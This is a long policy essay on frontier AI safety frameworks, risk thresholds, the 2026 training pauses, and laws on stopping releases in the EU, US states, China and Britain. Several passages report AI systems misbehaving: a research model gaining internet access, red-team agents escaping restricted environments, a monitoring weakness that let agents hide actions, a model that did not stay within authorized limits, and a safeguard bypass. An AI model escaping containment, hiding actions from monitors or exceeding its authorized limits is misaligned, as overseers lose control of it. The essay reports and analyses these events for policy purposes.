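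Anthropic also claims that its threat modeling is sufficient, and this claim has no such backup. If the company has overlooked an important kind of danger, its arguments about the dangers it did consider can't make up for that. If Anthropic were 95% certain of this claim, it could reasonably be at most 95% certain that its whole argument held.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce a safety case, meaning structured safety documentation, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The rule would also cover models that are never released to the public, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

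Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts developers can yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new and complex ways at each level of ability. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. Outsiders mainly need to know whether anyone independent can reject a safety case.

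### How much risk is acceptable?

A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer should add safeguards, but it doesn't limit how much danger may remain afterward. A risk threshold sets that limit as the highest acceptable probability of a given harm.

Aviation regulators use risk thresholds. Manufacturers have to show that each possible catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. American regulators derived this figure from experience. Serious accidents had occurred about once in a million flight hours, and system failures had caused about a tenth of them. That made one such accident in 10 million hours, and the regulators divided this rate among an assumed 100 possible failures.

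AI developers can't simply adopt the same number, because they have no comparable accident record, no agreed list of possible failures, and no obvious equivalent of a flight hour. To show by testing alone that a model fails less than once in a billion runs, they would need about 3 billion independent runs without a failure.

Officials could still copy the regulators' reasoning by choosing an acceptable total risk and working backward. Suppose a government decided that AI may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert forecast discussed earlier was that AI would raise that chance from 0.3% to 1.5%, an increase of 1.2 points. To meet the limit, safeguards would have to remove about 92% of the added risk. If ten developers shared the limit equally, each could add only 0.01 points.

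A risk threshold depends on estimates as uncertain as those forecasts, while a developer can test directly for a capability. The two kinds of threshold work best together. A developer can use a risk threshold to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards and how strong the safeguards must be, then test each model for those capabilities. Stelling and colleagues recommend this approach, but all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

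A company that doesn't state a limit on acceptable risk still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't see it. The company also has a reason to set that limit too high, because the public would bear most of any harm. Anthropic itself writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Developers know more about their models than officials do, which is a good reason to have them supply the risk estimates but not to let them choose the limit.

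### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models or training in 2026. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June. Amodei, quoted in Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, said the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so.

In August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework and adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

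OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on October 1. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new offline environments the company built for training and testing.

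Outsiders have only partly checked this work. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

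OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. In November OpenAI gave it as an example of a model held back until it could meet the company's safety standards. Work on the series continued, and AISI reported test results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

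On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports that the company wanted to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

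Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when the safety work is finished. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. The blog's author still believes the delay was real, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Outside evaluators could settle such questions if they had enough access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to that of its employees.

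These decisions show that developers will sometimes accept costly delays. They are weaker evidence that written commitments bind developers, because a commitment binds only if it makes a company do something it would not otherwise have done. A company with no framework might well stop training after a model escapes its restrictions. When Anthropic postponed its next model, its policy no longer required a general pause, and most of the Mythos delay also came after the company had withdrawn its pledge. The best evidence that a framework affected a decision is OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August, when the company tightened its controls because the model might have reached the Critical threshold.

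None of these cases shows what would happen if a developer needed a year to make a model safe while its competitors kept going. The training pauses lasted days or weeks, and even the four-month delay of Mythos may have used up only part of Anthropic's lead.

### Outside criticism and the developers' replies

Collman and colleagues wrote their critique for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They believe that building superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. They reviewed five frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

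Collman and colleagues mainly object that developers guard against a list of dangers without estimating the total risk. A proper estimate would include the chance that a company had failed to think of a dangerous ability, detect one or find an adequate safeguard. None of the five frameworks set an acceptable level of remaining risk or described a process for estimating probabilities. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because researchers didn't yet understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding should make a company's estimate more uncertain and is no reason to leave the danger out.

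They also think companies have a financial reason to avoid this calculation, since an honest total might frighten investors and lead to regulation. Like other supporters of numerical estimates, they think even a guess is worth publishing, because outsiders can then criticize it. They cite NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop.

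Stelling and colleagues, who worked with SaferAI, reached similar conclusions by grading twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers nobody has yet identified. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could raise their scores considerably without new science.

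The grades are limited because they measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. They also rely on criteria from a model framework that SaferAI researchers helped develop. Stelling and colleagues graded the policies before Anthropic rewrote its own in 2026, removing the pledge to pause but adding regular public reports on risk.

Anthropic answers that AI is changing too quickly to specify in detail which tests and safeguards future models will need. Under its new policy, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each report, the company describes the danger that remains after safeguards and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that danger. The reports meet part of MIRI's demand, and outside reviewers such as METR can now dispute the reasoning. But the policy's standard is "a strong argument" that a model is safe, and it doesn't give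 a probability of catastrophe at which Anthropic would stop.

Amodei also argues that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how carefully companies build AI. He thinks a careful company at the frontier can push its competitors to adopt better practices, partly by attracting the best recruits. He considers halting AI development neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

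The policy advocate Nathan Calvin doubts that the company's conduct matches this view, citing its huge purchases of computing power, its spending on faster AI research and its withdrawn pledge. Amodei replied by listing decisions that had lost Anthropic money or time, including strict filters on biology questions and the delay of Mythos. Mowshowitz, who recounts the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the losses were substantial but thinks legitimate outside considerations forced Anthropic to make several of these decisions.

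## What does the law require before harm has occurred?

A developer that sets its own rules for releasing models can also change them. Most laws on frontier AI require developers to test, document and report, but leave the decision to release with the company. The main exceptions in force in December 2026 are the European Union's laws, which let officials have a model withdrawn, and China's, which require many public AI services to pass an assessment before launch. The United States has no comparable law, yet in June 2026 its government used export controls to force two models offline.

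### How lawmakers define a catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set the property damage threshold at $500 million.

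In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) treat dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage as the minimum for an AI catastrophe. They note that this threshold fits both SB 53 and the most severe tier of China's disaster relief plan.

These thresholds are far below the 10,000 or 100,000 deaths in the epidemic forecasts discussed earlier. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. The harm condition is therefore fairly easy to meet, and the strictness of such laws depends mostly on how much evidence they require and what officials can do with it.

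### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, even if no one has yet found a danger.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign must show equivalent compliance by other means. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code singles out four risks: loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

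A company that follows the code writes a safety framework before it puts a model on the market. The framework sorts models into risk tiers by measurable ability, with at least one tier above anything current models can do. The company also estimates when its models might pass the highest tier, so that officials can prepare. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

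The developer judges the evidence first, and the European Commission can then review it. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it can fine companies that refuse. It can also ask for safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", which is a lower standard than proof of harm. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, so an order may come too late for an open-weight model.

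### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they will add when a model crosses a threshold. They have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can fine a company that breaks its framework, but it can't block a release.

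*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. That evidence can then inform stricter or better-targeted laws.

This makes a company's written promises enforceable, but only while the company keeps them in its framework. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and gives its reasons, so the law's main protection against a weaker framework is public criticism.

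New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they test for catastrophic risks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Singer and colleagues report that Illinois has also adopted a framework, SB 315, similar to California's.

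Other states have found it harder to pass such laws. A Utah bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Zhang and colleagues think such laws generally stand unless Congress overrides them.

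### Voluntary federal schemes

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for tests of whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials completed the testing framework by its August deadline. The tests are meant to take place before a model's wider release, but the government can only invite companies to take part.

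The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too, so a company that ignored a warning from its outside auditor would risk its reputation but face no legal penalty.

The government also has limited means to check what companies tell it. The American testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

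### Emergency management in China

Chinese officials treat AI incidents as a kind of emergency to prepare for. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists them alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: officials try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, watch for warning signs, respond when one happens, and rebuild. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of user prompts and model outputs.

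China's power to stop a release before it has harmed anyone comes from a different rule, the Interim Measures of August 2023. They require a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people to register its model and pass a security assessment before launch.

However, the assessment mostly covers other dangers. A provider has to show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and works reliably. A model could pass and still be able to help someone make a pathogen. A separate national framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it isn't binding.

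Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers commit in advance to safeguards at set thresholds. They compare these measures to building codes for fire resistance, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes, which limit the losses. Plans for rescue and recovery, like fire escapes, are worth having, but they do little against a harm that spreads faster than officials can respond.

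| Measure | Trigger | Evidence required | Who judges it | Can the state stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Safety framework, evaluations, incident reports | Developer, then the Commission | Yes, mainly after launch |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Published framework, incident reports | Developer, with state checks | No |
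| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Detailed framework, incident reports | Developer, with state checks | No |
| US cyber tests, August 2026 | Company agrees to take part | Results of hacking tests | Federal government | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Company signs | Internal controls, outside audits | Company's board and auditors | No |
| China, Interim Measures | Public service that could influence opinion | Security assessment | Internet regulator | Yes, before launch |

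The EU comes closest to having both rules that address the relevant dangers and the power to stop a release. California's rules address those dangers, but the state can't stop a release. China can, but its rules mostly address other dangers.

### The June 2026 suspension

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) calls this Washington's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

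The order relied on export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter that cited national security powers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fable 5 et Mythos 5 suspendus* (2026). He told Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. American export rules already treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone three days after their launch.

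The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around the safeguards, and said officials had described only one limited method, and only verbally. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that the method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known, and said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same work. It added that thousands of hours of testing, some with the US government and AISI, had found no universal jailbreak.

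Most of this comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial reason to play down the evidence, and officials may have had information they couldn't share. But one of Anthropic's arguments doesn't depend on the details. AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. If one narrow bypass is enough to take a model off the market, no current frontier model could stay on sale.

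The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on July 1, in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, that it ended when the Commerce Department gave permission to restore the models. So the same department imposed the restriction, judged the evidence and decided when the danger had passed.

The remedy made this a very strong precaution, but very little public evidence supported it. The government also acted during a separate dispute, in which the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Anthropic had gone to court. Because the government published no standard of evidence, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was responding to a real danger, a misunderstanding or the wider dispute. People who favor strong precaution have as much reason to worry about this as Anthropic does, because a power that officials seem to use arbitrarily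 is unlikely to last long.

### American bills to block releases

Anthropic has since drafted a bill that would put such decisions before a judge. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the draft, which Politico first reported on October 16. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

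The draft would require developers to test their models and let independent evaluators examine them. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The draft forbids any other part of the government from suspending a model, and under its rules Lutnick's letter would not have been enough.

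The bill would also override some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its known provisions concern risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The original text barred states from adding duties in those three areas. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November.

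This revision could matter because states could go further than a federal law that is only a minimum, for instance by adding stricter audits. If the federal law is also a maximum, a weak one would be worse for safety than no federal law in states that already have stronger rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the practical problem of who would decide which state laws are "more protective".

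Senate negotiators have discussed a broader bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their September draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, so it could cover dangers that nobody has listed.

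None of these proposals is law. Democrats won both chambers in November, and many voters told pollsters that AI had influenced their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, still find it unclear what Congress will do and think states may move faster. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in frontier safety but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If a bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

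### Is an "imminent" test precautionary?

Anthropic's draft and SB 53 set the same thresholds for deaths and damage, but SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material" risk, while Anthropic's draft covers a foreseeable, *imminent* one. SB 53's definition determines what companies must assess and disclose, while the draft's stricter definition determines when the government may act.

"Imminent" could mean that the harm itself is about to happen. On that reading, the test would rarely allow action against the dangers that worry people most. The median expert forecast discussed earlier implies that AI could add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year from human-caused epidemics. If ten developers contributed equally, each would add 120, more than twice the draft's threshold of 50. But an epidemic would still be unlikely in any particular year, so a judge could reasonably find that none was imminent.

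"Imminent" could also mean that the danger already exists, even if the harm comes later. American courts have read it this way in environmental law. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the Supreme Court required a present threat but accepted that its effects might not appear until later. A model that gives novices real help with a pathogen would pose a present threat from the day of its release. If judges applied this reading to AI, the test would be much closer to precaution.

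Even then, the Commerce Department would bear the burden of proof before the judge. When tests are inconclusive, as they often are, the model stays on the market. Wingspread's rule would take it off the market. Rio's rule would not necessarily do so, but a judge's refusal to act *because* the science was uncertain would conflict with it.

Once a developer has published an open-weight model, a judge who has waited until an attack looks close can't recall it. Under a precautionary test, the judge would therefore consider how soon the last chance to prevent the harm will pass, as well as how soon the harm will come.

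The June suspension is the best argument for the imminence test. Officials withdrew a product that Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people used, apparently because of one narrow bypass. A demanding standard and an independent judge would make such a suspension much harder. The draft is precautionary about collecting evidence, since developers would have to submit to testing even without any sign of danger. Its weakness is that an evaluator could find a serious but not imminent risk, and the government would have no power under the bill to stop the release.

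Courts can already reduce this problem by granting a short temporary order on incomplete evidence and requiring a stronger case before extending it. In an AI case, a judge could delay an irreversible release for a few weeks of further tests without giving officials the power to block it indefinitely.

### Britain's lack of a power to stop

Britain has one of the world's leading AI testing bodies, AISI, but no law that lets the government act on AISI's findings. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's protections, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator. Companies cooperate voluntarily, so nothing guarantees that AISI will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when its assessment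 is less favorable than the company's.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights had described the same gap in September in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. It found that existing laws apply mainly when someone uses an AI system, which leaves responsibility with users rather than the companies that designed it.

Developers told the House of Commons business committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that companies use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI. The regulator could have outsiders check developers' safety claims. It could also halt dangerous training runs and tests,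 hold back or ban a release, and shut down a service whose risks nobody can control.

This plan divides the work differently from Anthropic's draft. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk is acceptable. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limit. Keeping enforcement separate from AISI would protect its access to developers, who might share less with an institute that could also shut them down. The plan also covers training and internal use, which would include tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

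A British power to stop the training or release of AI models would have limited reach. The committee notes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. A British regulator could keep a service out of Britain, but it couldn't stop an American company from training a model or a Chinese company from publishing one that people in Britain could download.

The government has so far concentrated on international agreement. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will sign in November 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also created a cabinet committee on AI and asked companies to be open about risks and to work with AISI. Companies are still not required to do either. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation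 Look Like*, an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is before Parliament, but private members' bills like this one seldom pass without the government's support.

### Does international law already require regulation?

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments don't have a free choice about whether to regulate. Their argument has four steps:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and is no longer limited to the environment.
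2. Human extinction is a serious and irreversible harm, and many experts consider it possible, so disagreement about its probability is no excuse for delay.
3. The principle obliges states to act and doesn't merely permit them to.
4. States also have a duty to protect the right to life, so they must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

International and European courts have supported the claim that precaution can create duties. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to due diligence, the duty to take reasonable care, and said this duty applies wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights referred to the precautionary principle when it ruled that Romania had violated residents' rights by failing to assess an industrial hazard seriously. European Union courts have required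 authorities to act on serious but incomplete evidence of health risks.

The first step is the weakest. The tribunal's 2011 opinion concerned seabed mining and described only "a trend" toward making precaution part of customary law, the rules that bind states because states consistently follow them as a matter of obligation. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a principle of general or customary law. In 1998, the WTO's appeals body said that, at least outside environmental law, the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation". The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks precaution does create duties for states, but he concluded in 2007 that in general international law it covers only the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite all these sources in their notes.

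They reply that the principle has spread into public health through treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and a WTO agreement on food safety. EU judges have also applied it to health and consumer safety. But EU judgments bind only EU members, and under the food safety agreement governments "may" take provisional measures but are not required to. The sea tribunal went further in 2024, saying that states "must" apply a precautionary approach to greenhouse gases, but it was interpreting duties to protect the marine environment. None of these authorities concerns a technology whose main danger is something other than pollution or an unsafe product.

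The right to life may be a more direct legal basis for requiring states to act, because it protects people whatever the source of the threat. A court could require a state to take reasonable care over a known danger to life without deciding whether precaution is a general principle. It would still have to decide how much evidence makes a danger "known", and this is the question on which Druzin and colleagues most need the precautionary principle.

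Even if Druzin and colleagues' whole argument succeeded, it would require less of states than it seems to. Due diligence obliges a state to make a reasonable effort but leaves it considerable choice of means. Druzin and colleagues fault existing rules for not addressing extinction, but the EU's code and SB 53 both cover loss of control, and a government could cite similar rules as evidence of care. They also acknowledge that the stronger reading of the precautionary principle, under which developers would have to prove their systems safe, doesn't yet have enough international support. Their argument would be much stronger against a government with no binding rules for frontier AI than against one that had chosen to require disclosure rather than impose a ban.

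## Should restrictions wait for evidence of harm?

"Evidence of harm" can mean a record of people already hurt, or test results and forecasts suggesting that people will be. A government that waits for a record of victims can't prevent the first catastrophe, and hardly anyone in the AI debate openly recommends waiting that long. The dispute is over how good the tests and forecasts must be before a government restricts anything, and what it should do in the meantime.

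### The veto of SB 1047

The best-known dispute over this question took place in California in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models, and the companies supplying their computing power, to have safeguards against catastrophic harm. Developers would also have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed the bill in an open letter, saying there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025).

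Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he wanted any solution to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and what they can do. He also objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous.

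Newsom wanted measurements of where the technology was heading, which researchers can supply before anyone is hurt. Supporters of SB 1047 answered that the bill already rested on evidence, so both sides claimed scientific support. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argues that the bill would mainly have required any developer spending $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow safety protocols of its own choosing. If he is right, the bill would have produced some of the information that Newsom found missing.

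On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three scholars to help lead the analysis he wanted, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). They were the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that Li had criticized the bill.

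*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) was the result. It treats modeling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, as evidence alongside observed harm. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor, and the California Governor's Office (2025) says the law builds on the report's recommendations. But SB 53 also requires less of developers than the vetoed bill, which The Hill describes as much stricter. Newsom may have changed his mind as much because the law was milder as because the report took a broader view of evidence.

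### The case for a high standard

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers, including Li, published the statement *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They warned that a major law could otherwise do more harm than good.

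They didn't apply this standard to every measure. They also wanted more transparency, laboratory tests for dangerous abilities and reports of real-world misuse, and they suggested that a registry of capable models might help. But they never defined "highly committal". A ban clearly qualifies, and a duty to register a model probably doesn't. SB 1047 was somewhere in between, so their principle couldn't settle the dispute that had prompted it.

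In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Martin Casado (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued for a stricter condition, that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk compared with existing computer systems. Decades of policy already cover those systems, and he thinks rules aimed at no new danger waste effort and can even weaken security. As an example of a false alarm, he noted that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. People had also feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he saw no meaningful example of this.

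Casado invests in AI companies. At a panel covered by Fortune (2024), he acknowledged that this made him biased and said he should have a voice in the debate but not drive it, though he had been driving the debate over SB 1047.

Past false alarms are fair evidence that people who warn about AI are sometimes wrong. How much this matters depends on the cost of heeding a warning. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $100 million if the warning is true. Even if 98 of every 100 warnings are false, taking the precaution all 100 times costs $100 million and saves $200 million. If each precaution costs $10 million, the same policy costs $1 billion and still saves only $200 million. A history of false alarms is therefore a good argument against restrictions only when they are expensive.

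### Marginal risk compared with what?

Measuring marginal risk keeps officials from restricting a model that adds no danger, but the result depends heavily on the baseline.

Suppose each new model makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did. No single release looks alarming compared with the one before it, but after ten releases the attacker's chance of success is 2.6 times what it was. A regulator could catch this by comparing every model with the tools available in one fixed year. That comparison measures how much danger the whole industry has added, but not how much restricting a single company would reduce it, because a criminal who loses access to one model can often switch to a rival's. To estimate that reduction, officials also have to compare the company's model with those already on the market.

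It is also unclear when Casado's condition would be met, because he doesn't say how well people must understand the marginal risk. The results of the largest laboratory trial with novices were consistent with anything from a modest reduction in success to more than a doubling. Someone who wanted to postpone regulation could cite results like that indefinitely.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

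Bommasani and colleagues proposed a partial answer to this problem, a "blueprint" that would match possible developments, such as a model gaining a certain ability, with policy responses. People who disagree about whether the ability will ever appear might still agree on what to do if it does.

Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, pointed out that this closely resembles the conditional commitments in developers' own safety frameworks. It described three views on who should be responsible for them:

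- Companies should make the commitments voluntarily.
- Governments should force companies to write commitments and keep them, but leave the content to the companies, as SB 1047 would have done.
- Governments should write the commitments themselves and force companies to comply.

Transformer's writer preferred the approach in SB 1047. He argued that companies under competitive pressure break voluntary promises, but that nobody yet knows enough about dangerous abilities to write specific triggers into law. He also worried that lawmakers who started only after a model had crossed a trigger might need another 24 months. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete would grow about 34-fold in that time.

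Agreeing on a trigger in advance moves the political argument to before the danger appears. Officials still have to choose the tests and decide whether an unclear result counts, and a danger that nobody foresaw will have no trigger. A trigger written into law would be harder to abandon than Anthropic's pledge to pause, but also harder to correct if it was based on the wrong measure.

Bommasani and a larger group, including Cuéllar and Chayes, published a follow-up in July 2025. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, Bommasani explains that they wanted policy to produce evidence faster so that a lack of good evidence wouldn't keep officials from acting. In 2024 they had said that what developers should disclose needed further study, but by 2025 they wanted governments to require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices. They also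 wanted governments to encourage testing before release and to give legal protection to outside researchers, who often have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards.

The follow-up also recommended further work on rules that set out in advance what evidence would trigger a response, like those already used in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. The group's position changed only in degree, because the 2024 statement had proposed early-warning tests as well as the blueprint, but the change brought it much closer to its critics.

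### Why the available evidence may be skewed

Casper and colleagues, the best-known of those critics, agree that policy needs evidence, but they object to waiting for it because they think the evidence that reaches officials is systematically skewed.

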